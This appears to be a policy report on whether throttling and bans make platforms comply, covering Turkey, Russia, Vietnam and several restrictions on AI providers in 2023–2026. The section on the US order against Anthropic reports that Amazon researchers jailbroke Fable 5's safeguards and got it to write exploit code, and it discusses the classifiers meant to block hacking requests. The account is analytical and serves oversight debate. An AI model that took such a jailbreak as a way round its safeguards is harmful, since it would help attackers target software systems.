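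Facebook tried to keep its concession reversible as well. It said it would keep its content rules and its process for reviewing government requests the same, and would withdraw the representative if Turkey put pressure on either. Figures on removals before and after 2021 would show what changed better than these promises do. But removals could rise just because Turkey issued more orders, so the more useful figure is the share of orders that each platform carried out.

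Turkey's Constitutional Court has since annulled part of the system behind those orders (Anayasa Mahkemesi, 2024). Ruling on a challenge to Law 7253 by more than 130 members of parliament, it struck down the article that let judges order the removal of content that violated someone's personal rights, with effect from October 2024. The penalty ladder remained in force, so the state kept its means of forcing companies to appoint a representative but lost some of its power to give that representative orders.

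### Harsher penalties for harder demands

Turkey has since attached bandwidth cuts to demands that cost platforms much more than an appointment.

| Breach | Before the first cut | Cuts | What compliance ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No representative (2020) | Two fines, advertising ban | 50%, then up to 90% | Ban, cuts and three quarters of the fines |
| Withholding user data (2022) | Nothing | 90% | The cut |
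| Ignoring the regulator's removal orders (2022) | Advertising ban, possibly at the same time | 50%, then up to 90% | The cuts only |
| Game platforms' duties (2026) | Two fines | 30%, then up to 50% | Cuts and three quarters of the fines |
| Social networks' child-protection duties (2026) | Fine, advertising ban | Two cuts, the second up to 90% | Ban and cuts |

The rule on user data has almost no intermediate steps. If a foreign network's representative refuses to identify suspects in certain criminal cases, a prosecutor can ask a judge in Ankara for an immediate 90% bandwidth cut. The crimes include child sexual abuse and espionage, but also publicly spreading misleading information, which could cover a government critic's post. A company can appoint a representative without compromising its principles much, but it can't undo the disclosure of a critic's identity.

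Under the rule on removal orders, the bandwidth cut ends once a network removes the content, but the advertising ban can continue for its full term of up to six months. A network that expects to lose its advertising either way has less reason to comply quickly, although it still benefits from ending the cut.

Law 7578 of May 2026 extended the ladder of penalties to game platforms and to child protection on social networks. Social networks may no longer serve children under 15, must check users' ages, and must offer a separate service to older children. Networks with more than ten million daily accesses must also carry out urgent removal orders within an hour.

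Lawyers disagree about how deep the cuts for game platforms can go. The Chambers summary gives 30% and 50%, while CMS and *Amendments To Law No. 5651 And New Obligations For Digital Game Platforms* (Çetin Kumkumoğlu, 2026) give 50% and 90%. The official text in Resmî Gazete supports the lower figures, since it sets the first cut at 30%. The higher figures seem to come from the social media ladder. Both sources that give them also mention an advertising ban, which isn't in the official ladder for games.

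Çetin Kumkumoğlu calls the earlier penalties a "strong compliance driver" and expects game platforms to comply similarly, but worries that the penalties will be disproportionate for small platforms. Game platforms must appoint a representative at a tenth of the traffic threshold for social networks. A small foreign games shop might find it cheaper to leave Turkey than to comply.

Neither of the 2026 penalty ladders can have led to a bandwidth cut yet. Game platforms cannot face one until the end of January 2027. Even a social network fined on the day the duties began would face an advertising ban in December and its first bandwidth cut in March.

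### Would the ladder reach an AI provider?

Law 5651, as amended in May 2026, has no category for AI providers. It defines a social network as a service that lets users create, view or share content for social interaction. That could cover a chatbot built into a social network, but probably not a separate one that people use alone. Parliament could easily close the gap, since it extended the law to game platforms by adding four definitions and one article.

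An AI provider would probably appoint a representative as readily as Facebook did, but that is weak evidence of how it would respond to a more burdensome demand, such as handing over users' conversations. The advertising ban would have little effect on a provider that earns its money from subscriptions. A ban on new subscriptions from Turkish customers would be a closer equivalent, though it would deny the service to people who wanted it.

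The law does not specify what the 90% bandwidth cut is measured against, and the effect of a cut would depend on this. If internet providers reduced the speed of each user's connection by 90%, a text chatbot would still have far more bandwidth than it needs. If they limited the service's total traffic to a tenth of its normal level, a text chatbot could suffer as badly as a video site. The large social networks complied before anyone had to settle the question.

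## Did throttling make platforms comply in Russia and Vietnam?

Vietnam slowed Facebook for about seven weeks in 2020, and Russia slowed Twitter for most of 2021, a penalty that Turkey had only threatened. Each company partly complied within about two months. Russia later slowed YouTube, WhatsApp and Telegram, and none of the three is known to have given in.

### Twitter in 2021

Roskomnadzor, the Russian communications regulator, had sent Twitter more than 28,000 removal requests since 2017, according to Meduza. In the first half of 2020, Twitter acted on only about 20% of the 8,949 requests it received. Russia also fined Twitter 4 million roubles (about $55,000) for storing Russians' data abroad, but the fine had no effect.

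In January 2021, tens of thousands of Russians protested against the jailing of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Officials accused social networks of leaving up posts that urged children to join in. On 10 March the regulator began slowing Twitter, saying the site still carried 3,168 banned items. It publicly stressed child sexual abuse material, drugs and the encouragement of suicide, but Human Rights Watch (2021) pointed out that the authorities had spent the previous weeks pressing Twitter and other companies to censor calls to protest.

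Less than a week later the regulator threatened to block Twitter. It set a deadline of 15 May, according to Reuters (2021). On 17 May it announced that Twitter had removed 91% of the banned items, leaving 563 of about 5,900. It dropped the threat of a block and stopped slowing Twitter on landlines, but not on mobile devices. To end the rest of the slowdown, Twitter had to delete the remaining banned items and, in future, delete banned posts within 24 hours of a notice, according to *Russia won't block Twitter, but partial slowdown to continue* (Litvinova, 2021).

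All these figures come from the regulator, and they are hard to reconcile. If 3,168 items were online in March, the May total of 5,900 must include either thousands of items the regulator added during the slowdown or posts Twitter had deleted earlier. Measured against the March figure, the number of banned items still online fell by 82%, not 91%, which is still a big change for a company that had been ignoring most requests.

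Twitter gave a different account, saying it had removed or restricted all the flagged content that violated its existing policies against child sexual exploitation, the promotion of suicide and drug sales. It had previously refused to take down calls to protest, and the regulator listed such calls among the 563 items that remained. The slowdown may therefore have made Twitter enforce its own rules faster while giving the Kremlin little of the political censorship it wanted. A breakdown of the deleted posts would settle whether that happened.

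Besides throttling, Twitter faced fines and the threat of a block. The fines probably mattered least, since they came to 38.4 million roubles (about $512,000) in 2021 and the earlier fine had achieved nothing. The effect of the threat is harder to separate from that of the throttling. Litvinova notes that Russia had often threatened to block Twitter and Facebook but had never done it, probably for fear of public anger. The slowdown made the threat more believable because the same equipment could also block the site.

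Continued throttling achieved less. In November 2021, Russia was still slowing Twitter on mobile devices, and the regulator counted 761 undeleted posts, 198 more than in May (Stolyarov, 2021, *Russia says Twitter mobile slowdown to remain*). Twitter may have been refusing the hardest requests, or the regulator may have been adding new ones faster than Twitter dealt with them. Either way, Twitter could end the penalty only by deleting every post on a list that the regulator could lengthen at any time.

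### Blocks in 2022 and the slowing of YouTube

Russia throttled Twitter and Facebook again within days of invading Ukraine in February 2022. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's president of global affairs, said the company had refused an order from the authorities to stop fact-checking and labelling posts by four state-owned media organisations. The regulator accused Twitter of spreading false information about the war, and after about a week it blocked both platforms. Twitter responded by opening a version of its site on Tor, a network that helps people get round censorship.

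In principle, either company could have ended the penalty by obeying. But they had only a few days, and obeying meant helping a government at war control what its citizens read about the war. The block on Twitter, now called X, continued after the company changed owners. Russians still needed a VPN to open the site in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026).

In July 2024, Alexander Khinshtein, who chaired the Russian parliament's information committee, announced that YouTube's speed on computers would drop by up to 40%, and by up to 70% a week later. He said the measure was aimed at YouTube's management, not Russian users. Officials wanted Google, which owns YouTube, to obey Russian law and restore the Russian channels it had removed. However, the state telecoms company Rostelecom blamed the slowdown on Google, saying it had neglected its equipment in Russia.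 Google said it had not caused the problem.

The slowdown drove away most of YouTube's Russian audience, but it doesn't seem to have made Google comply. Google had stopped selling advertising in Russia in March 2022, so it lost very little revenue when Russian viewers left. Some of the channels Russia wanted restored belonged to people or organisations under Western sanctions, so restoring them could have caused Google legal trouble at home. Russian courts had also let Google's fines compound to a sum that no company could pay. Officials never withdrew their offer to restore YouTube if Google obeyed, but the offer was worth almost nothing to Google.

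### WhatsApp and Telegram

Russia restricted WhatsApp and Telegram more gradually. According to SecurityLab's *Мыши плакали, кололись, но скачали обходы* (2026), the regulator limited voice calls on both in August 2025, saying that criminals used them for fraud. It confirmed further measures that autumn. In December it warned WhatsApp that it would be blocked completely unless it complied with Russian law, and in February 2026 it slowed Telegram further. By June neither app worked in Russia without a VPN.

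Russia restricted one feature, then the speed and then the whole service over ten months, which is about as graduated as a penalty can be. The companies responded by accusing Russia of trying to push people onto less secure apps that the government controls. Officials have been promoting Max, a state-backed messaging app owned by the Russian company VK, as part of a drive for "digital sovereignty".

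The penalty is still formally reversible. Russia's presidential human rights council, which advises the president but can't lift a restriction, said in July 2026 that Telegram and other foreign platforms could go on working if they obeyed Russian law and respected citizens' information rights, according to Vedomosti's *В СПЧ назвали условие для работы Telegram* (2026). That condition is so broad that a company couldn't be sure it had met it. Officials would also have a reason to find further fault with a company that did comply, because it would attract users whom the government wanted on Max.

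### How many users did the apps lose?

Published figures on the two apps come from three firms that count different things, and they seem to contradict each other. By June 2026, WhatsApp had reportedly lost 43% of its Russian audience and Telegram 49%. By October, WhatsApp was reported to be growing again and Telegram to have more users than before the restrictions.

| Measure | Counted by | Period | WhatsApp | Telegram |
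|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily reach | Rodnaya Rech, an advertising group | January to May 2026 | Down 43%, to 25.6 million | Down 49%, to 40.2 million |
| Daily audience, over-12s | Mediascope, an audience research firm | April to August 2026 | Down 24%, to 22.6 million | Down 33%, to 33.8 million |
| Monthly users, Android only | Digital Budget, a consultancy | September 2025 to September 2026 | Down 30%, to 57.9 million | Up 26%, to 114 million |

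The first row comes from SecurityLab's *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%* (2026) and the other two from its October article.

Both daily measures show large losses, and the second shows them continuing into August. Digital Budget counts anyone who opens the app and does something in it at least once a month. Someone who used Telegram every day in January and once a week in August would count once in each month's figure, but would add only a seventh as much to the daily average in August. So the most likely explanation is that most people kept the apps but used them much less often.

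The growth reported in October therefore holds only for monthly users, and the evidence for it is weak in WhatsApp's case. WhatsApp's monthly Android audience rose by 1.7% in July and 4.4% in August, the first increases in a year according to CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026), but fell by 0.5% in September.

The totals can't be compared across rows, because Digital Budget leaves out iPhones, and VPNs make it harder to tell which users are in Russia. The losses also aren't all due to the restrictions on the apps. Russia's security service, the FSB, has been ordering telecoms companies to shut down mobile internet for days at a time, which it justifies as a defence against Ukrainian drones. One outage in Moscow in March 2026 lasted nearly three weeks. WhatsApp's recovery can't all be attributed to VPNs either, because Apple and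 Google removed Max from their app stores that summer, and some Max users may have gone back to WhatsApp.

### What VPNs do to the pressure

Russians downloaded the five most popular VPNs from Google's app store 9.2 million times in March 2026, 14 times as often as in March 2025, according to Digital Budget figures in the Straits Times article. Some people were counted more than once because they download one VPN after another as the regulator restricts them. Even so, many Russians were clearly willing to go to some trouble to keep using restricted apps.

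Users also seem to get better at getting around blocks over time. SecurityLab's *Заблокированные, но живее всех живых* (2026) reports that Instagram, blocked since 2022, increased its daily reach in Russia by 19% between January and May 2026, to 7.4 million. Discord, a chat service that Russia blocked in 2024, grew by 21%. Both audiences are small next to Telegram's, but they grew while Telegram's daily reach halved. Such a penalty may hurt a company most in its first months, so a company that expects its users to adapt has a reason to wait rather than comply.

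Advertisers stayed with Telegram too. They spent 11% more on it in May 2026 than in April, although Russia's competition authority considered such advertising illegal. CNews' *Блокировки нипочем. Рекламодатели увеличивают бюджеты в Telegram* (2026) explains that the authorities had not yet started fining anyone for it. Not all of this money reaches Telegram, because many advertisers pay channel owners directly. Still, enforcing the advertising ban might have put more pressure on the company than slowing its app did.

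In the first section's formula, VPNs reduce *P*, the cost of the penalty to the company, but not to zero, because a user who checks an app once a week instead of every day sees fewer adverts. An AI provider that sells subscriptions might lose less than a social network, because a subscriber who connects through a VPN pays the same monthly fee, as long as their bank card still works.

To restore the pressure, a government has to act against VPNs, which also harms businesses that have no part in the dispute. Since April 2026, Russian banks, government offices and large online retailers have blocked visitors who have a VPN switched on, as the regulator instructed. Traffic to Wildberries, Russia's largest online shop, fell by 10% at about the same time. The Straits Times describes an interior designer in Moscow who switches on a VPN to message friends abroad, switches it off to buy a train ticket,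 and keeps Max on a second phone for work.

The restrictions have probably also hurt the government's popularity. President Vladimir Putin's approval rating in a state poll fell from 75.1% in February to 65.6% in April, ahead of a parliamentary election in September. Anger about the internet was one likely cause, alongside rising prices, taxes and the war. In April Putin told lawmakers that relying only on bans and restrictions was "counterproductive", but two months later both apps were still unusable without a VPN.

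### Facebook in Vietnam

Vietnam's state-owned telecoms companies slowed Facebook by taking its cache servers in the country offline from mid-February to early April 2020. Those servers stored copies of popular content so that users didn't have to fetch it from abroad. Taking them offline didn't require equipment that could recognise Facebook's traffic. Facebook became unusable at times, according to VOA's *Facebook Agreed to Censor Posts After Vietnam Slowed Traffic, say Sources*, which carries the original Reuters report.

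The account of the slowdown comes from two anonymous sources at Facebook. They said the company usually resisted requests to hide posts from users in one country, but had promised to restrict "significantly more" posts critical of the state. The telecoms companies then turned the servers back on, according to the sources. Facebook confirmed publicly that it was restricting content on the government's instructions, to keep its services "available and usable" for millions of people. The Vietnamese government didn't comment.

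This penalty was very poorly targeted. Human Rights Watch (2020) explained that Facebook's traffic moved onto the international cables and overloaded them, which slowed internet use across Vietnam. The slowdown came just as the Covid-19 pandemic was making people depend more on the internet.

State media blamed repairs to undersea cables, and the telecoms companies apologised for the poor service. Meanwhile, the government was negotiating with Facebook in private. A government can therefore use a slowdown to make a company comply while denying it to the public, so deniability is a weaker clue to the purpose of a slowdown than the Iranian case suggested. Denial also helps the government avoid blame, because users may blame a broken cable instead.

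According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Facebook, Google Accused of Complicity in State Censorship in Vietnam*, Facebook's own counts show that it restricted 77 posts in Vietnam in the second half of 2019 and 834 in the first half of 2020. These counts don't measure the share of government requests that Facebook granted, so they would also rise if the government made more requests.

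Vietnam's information minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, said that Facebook's compliance had risen from about 30% of requests to 70–75%, and by October 2020 he put it at 95%. Amnesty International's *Let Us Breathe!* (2020) dates the 70–75% figure to August 2020, but the article it cites is from August 2019. If the article's date is right, most of the increase came before the slowdown. A rate of 70% is also hard to reconcile with only 77 restricted posts in six months, unless the minister was counting posts that Facebook had deleted under its own rules.

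The slowdown probably helped make Facebook comply. Facebook's sources said it did, even though admitting this was against the company's interest, and the servers came back online once Facebook had agreed. But the minister's figures suggest that Facebook was already moving toward compliance.

In August 2020 the government asked Facebook to censor more content, and threatened to shut it down in Vietnam if it refused. A senior Facebook official complained to Reuters that the company had kept its side of the April agreement and had expected the government to do the same. Reuters' *Vietnam threatens to shut down Facebook over censorship requests* reported in November that the company was still refusing.

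Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, then personally decided to comply before the Communist Party's congress in January 2021, according to three people quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The case against Mark Zuckerberg* (2021). He argued that leaving Vietnam would harm free speech there even more. Facebook blocked more than 2,200 posts in the second half of 2020. This time the government only had to threaten Facebook, presumably because the slowdown a few months earlier had shown the company what the government was willing to do.

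The number of items restricted in Vietnam has kept growing. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, restricted more than 3,200 in the first half of 2024, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook blocks post on alleged sex assault by Vietnamese officials* (2024). Meta's own page, *Vietnam*, last updated for the second half of 2025, reports over 5,300. Former employees quoted in the Sun Journal said that Meta's guidelines for Vietnam include a list of top party officials, and that Meta generally removes posts criticising them.

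Meta still bargains, though. In August 2026 the Ministry of Public Security demanded that it restrict 100 pages and profiles linked to exiled political groups and activists. Meta risked having its services restricted if it refused. Meta's *Case studies* records that it temporarily restricted 23 and took no action on the other 77. The ministry also wanted the algorithms of Threads, another Meta service, to demote discussion of a traffic incident. Meta removed the subject from the trending topics but left the posts in users' feeds and search results.

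Foreign companies have also helped Vietnam much less with identifying users than with hiding posts. Legal Initiatives for Vietnam (2024), a human rights organisation, found that the companies complied with very few requests for user data and kept sensitive data outside the country. As with Turkey's rule on storing data, they complied most with the demand that the government had backed with a technical penalty.

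### Why did only some companies give way?

| Case | Demand | Local revenue | Local substitutes | Apparent aim | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook in Vietnam, 2020 | Restrict more criticism of the state | Up to about $1 billion a year | None that was popular | Compliance | Gave in twice |
| Twitter in Russia, 2021 | Delete listed posts, and future ones within 24 hours | Probably small | Some | Compliance | Deleted most of them |
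| Facebook and Twitter in Russia, 2022 | Stop checking state media or spreading "false" war news | Small | Some | Control of war news | Refused |
| YouTube in Russia, from 2024 | Restore channels and obey Russian law | Almost none | Partial | Mixed | Refused |
| WhatsApp and Telegram in Russia, 2025–26 | Obey Russian law | Small for WhatsApp, larger for Telegram | Max | Mostly departure | Refused |

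A narrow demand seems to make compliance more likely, but it isn't essential. Russia gave Twitter a list of posts to delete, and Twitter may have been willing to delete most of them anyway. Facebook accepted Vietnam's demand even though it was open-ended.

Money better explains Facebook's compliance. Two sources told Reuters that Facebook earned nearly $1 billion a year in Vietnam, but the market researcher Ants put the country's entire digital advertising market at about $550 million in 2018, with 70% going to Facebook and Google together. At the higher figure, seven weeks of revenue is about $135 million, hundreds of times what Russia fined Twitter in 2021. Facebook didn't lose all of that, since the site was slowed, not shut down, but it had far more to lose than Google did when Russia slowed YouTube. Revenue doesn't explain why Twitter made a concession in Russia, where it probably earned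 little. Twitter may have done so because it had to give up little.

Local substitutes make a government's threat to cut off a foreign service more believable, because citizens would still have an alternative, but they also make the government less eager to have the service back. None of the social networks Vietnam had tried to launch had caught on, and some 60 million people used Facebook to talk, shop and sell. The government needed Facebook to stay, so its offer to restore the servers was believable. Russia has a local substitute, Max, which had a daily reach of 68.6 million in May 2026, so WhatsApp has little reason to think the government would reward it for complying.

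Inferring from the messaging apps' noncompliance that Russia wanted them to leave would be circular. The promotion of Max is separate evidence that Russia wanted this, but different officials may want different things. The senior officials who relied on Telegram to get out the vote in 2026, for example, were upset to lose it. Pushing out a foreign company also doesn't guarantee that a domestic one gains. When Russia slowed Telegram, the audience of messaging apps from China, Turkey, Korea and elsewhere in Asia grew by almost 60% in March 2026.

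Nobody can say how much each of these conditions mattered, because there are so few cases and several of the conditions changed together. But both companies that made concessions faced a government that still wanted their service and restored at least part of it in return.

Vietnam's method would hardly work on a text chatbot. A cache is useful because many people watch the same video, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer each time. Users could also switch to a rival chatbot more easily than they could leave Facebook, because they wouldn't have to persuade their friends to move too. That would make a threat against an AI provider more believable than one against Facebook, but it would also make it easier for a government to accept the provider's departure.

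Much of what Russia demanded of Twitter in 2021 resembles what a regulator might ask of an AI provider, such as making a chatbot refuse to give advice on suicide methods. Most providers' own rules already require this. Twitter's response suggests that throttling can make a company comply faster with demands of this kind. None of the companies in Russia or Vietnam was told to withdraw its main product, as an AI provider would be if a regulator judged its best model unsafe.

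## What happened when governments restricted AI providers?

On 12 June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic, an American AI provider, to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company switched both off for everyone that evening, and the public regained access to Fable 5 19 days later. Italy had forced ChatGPT offline in 2023, but that order affected only one country. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports that the research firm Gartner called the US action the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, which overlooks the Italian case.

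Governments have also restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and Elon Musk's Grok. Unlike the social media cases, these are direct evidence about AI providers. But no government is known to have slowed an AI service in steps to make its provider comply.

### Off in an evening

Anthropic had released the two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only vetted organisations could use it, to find and fix software flaws. Fable 5 was for the public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

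Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company got, but on either account it was less than a day. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours early on 12 June trying to get the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said a 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

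Lutnick could act this quickly because he used a type of letter that immediately requires a single company to get an export licence. Such a letter avoids the public consultation that a new rule would need (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

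The order formally restricted only some users. But it covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged on. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government knew this and wanted the models offline for Americans too. A provider can limit a restriction to certain users only if it can identify them. AI providers know which plan a customer pays for and which features they use, but they don't normally verify the customer's nationality.

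The order also depended on Anthropic switching off its own product, but the company is based in the United States, where its managers could have faced prosecution if it had refused. Italy and Vietnam could not have put the same pressure on it.

### Back in stages

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington within days. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June, but two days later the two sides were said to be working on a deal.

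On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 again. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) noted that his letter didn't mention Fable 5. Mythos 5 therefore came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government could name everyone who would have it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of institutions "at any time".

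The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Not all earlier users of Mythos 5 regained access. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government over access for other partners, including those abroad. The company no longer needed a licence to serve them but was evidently still waiting for approval.

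The order contained no condition that would end it automatically, so the same official had to make a new decision for each step in loosening the restrictions.

### What did the government want fixed?

Officials gave several reasons for the order, and each would have called for a different remedy.

One concern was the jailbreak. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Better safeguards on Fable 5 would address this concern. But the jailbreak doesn't explain why Mythos 5 had to be withdrawn too, since its users already had the model with fewer safeguards.

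iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's letter instead cited the risk that the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Officials were already worried about who was using Mythos. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the order to a fear that China had gained access. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, wrote that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic would address that concern by serving fewer customers rather than by improving its classifier.

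An official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could do nothing to meet that condition.

A company facing all three demands can't easily work out what would end the penalty. The settlement eventually addressed the first two with a new classifier for Fable 5 and an approved list for Mythos 5.

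### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the need for it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the statement, the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law.

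Anthropic later tested the claim and found that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, which Anthropic hadn't mentioned in its first statement. All eight other models Anthropic tested could write that code too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

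Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom the company had shown the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response was out of line with the report's contents. More than 80 security executives and experts also signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. The government has published nothing that would let outsiders check its account. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks described the jailbreak as making a "cyber weapon" operable. That description is hard to reconcile with a small older model producing the same code.

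### What each side conceded

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so part of the burden falls on users. The company promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to Lutnick's summary in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will also report malicious activity. These are real concessions, but the company had already been giving the government models to test before release for nearly two years.

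Officials had reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, but the government settled for a fix to one known technique. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that no AI provider can offer safeguards that are impossible to bypass. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that both its old and its new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If they thought that about the old ones, it is unclear why the model had to stay offline while the company built new ones.

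Much of this remains private. Bloomberg obtained the June letter, but the Commerce Department hasn't published its evidence, the list of approved institutions or the standard that Anthropic had to meet. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress asked what criteria would be used to lift the order and who would decide. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the order in court but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so no judge ruled on it. The administration's wider framework for reviewing new models was also unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described it as a de facto licensing system.

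Other companies were affected sooner. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. OpenAI did this without a formal order. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person had told Axios after the shutdown.

The outage also affected people outside the dispute. The European Union had secured an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, then lost it within days. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, which limited the harm for anyone who could switch. But even after the order was lifted, another could follow, and a security manager quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* thought the return of Fable 5 might not be enough to win back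 trust abroad.

### Could the government have used milder remedies?

Maldonado argues in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that the government should have treated the jailbreak like any other security flaw, by describing it to Anthropic in confidence and setting a deadline for a fix. If the fix failed, the government could have required extra safeguards around the one dangerous capability or limited the most capable models to trusted users. Maldonado would reserve a worldwide shutdown for a credible risk of catastrophic harm.

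Maldonado's best evidence is the settlement, which used tiered access for Mythos 5. That option was available on 12 June as well as 26 June, because officials already had a list of users and didn't need two weeks to vet them. They had approved 111 organisations only weeks earlier, and Anthropic had chosen its first American partners in consultation with security agencies. The government could have suspended the 50 or so additions on the first evening and left the rest alone.

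The argument is weaker for Fable 5, because anyone could sign up for it. Anthropic could have sent all security-related requests to an older model while it worked on a fix, as it already did with requests that the classifiers flagged. But the reported technique looked much like ordinary debugging, so a filter broad enough to catch it immediately might have made the model useless to many programmers, though everyone else would still have been better off than with a shutdown.

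Officials would reply that they tried something milder first. One told Politico that they turned to export controls only after pleading with the company for hours, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause or a fix would have prevented the order. If Anthropic did dismiss the warning, officials had reason to doubt that it would use a longer deadline well. But 90 minutes is far too short to train and test a classifier, so withdrawing the models was the only demand Anthropic could have met in that time.

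The case for acting quickly is strongest if the jailbreak gave the public the hacking abilities of Mythos. An attacker might need only hours to break into a hospital or bank, and restoring safeguards afterwards wouldn't undo the damage. A three-day outage would then be much less harmful than three days of that risk. If weaker models could already do the same things, the outage made no one safer. On 12 June officials couldn't be sure which was true. They had the Amazon report, calls from at least five other companies, and a denial from the company that had the most to lose.

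That uncertainty could justify switching the model off for a weekend, but not for 19 days, because the main factual question was easy to test. Anyone with the Amazon report could have given the same code to GPT-5.5 and compared the answers.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, tries to provide for both speed and restraint. An independent agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim, could then order a temporary remedy, and would have to publish its reasoning within 30 days. The remedy would depend on the danger:

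- For a narrow jailbreak, the company would repair the fault and monitor use.
- If the model gave moderate help to misusers, the company would limit access and keep fuller logs.
- If users could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, the agency would impose temporary restrictions.
- An acute threat to national security would trigger an emergency order.

This scheme is meant to contain danger rather than to impose graduated penalties, and it wouldn't have settled the June dispute by itself. Anthropic thought the jailbreak belonged at the bottom of such a list, and the government put it at the top. The 72-hour check by a third party would have helped. Rasser argues that three days is enough because the agency would already have tested the model before release. However, the existing government testing centre has only about 30 staff, and a model available to millions would stay online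 during the check.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. This limit wouldn't have shortened the Fable 5 order, which lasted 18 days, but it might have changed the negotiations because Anthropic would have known the date by which the government had to present new evidence or let the order expire.

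### ChatGPT in Italy

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order requiring OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The Garante objected that OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on so much of it, and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users from ChatGPT.

Italy's restriction began as abruptly as the American one, but the conditions for lifting it were much clearer. Within two weeks the Garante published a list of what OpenAI had to do, most of it by 30 April. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy information, a form for Europeans to keep their data out of training, and a step asking users to confirm their age. The Garante let OpenAI return before doing the hardest part, proper age verification, which it had until the autumn to introduce.

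The Garante lifted the restriction once OpenAI complied, but it kept investigating and fined the company €15 million in December 2024. A regulator may reasonably punish past conduct after lifting a block, but a company deciding whether to cooperate will take the risk of a later fine into account.

Many Italians found ways around the block before OpenAI restored access to ChatGPT. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for getting around censorship rose at the same time, and the Italians adapted much faster than Russian users of Telegram had.

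### DeepSeek in South Korea

South Korea used a milder restriction. After DeepSeek became popular in January 2025, the country's privacy regulator asked the company how it handled personal data. DeepSeek admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law and agreed to suspend new downloads from 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

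The regulator found that DeepSeek had been sending users' prompts, without their consent, to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped in April, published a privacy policy in Korean and let users refuse some transfers of their data. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after a 72-day suspension.

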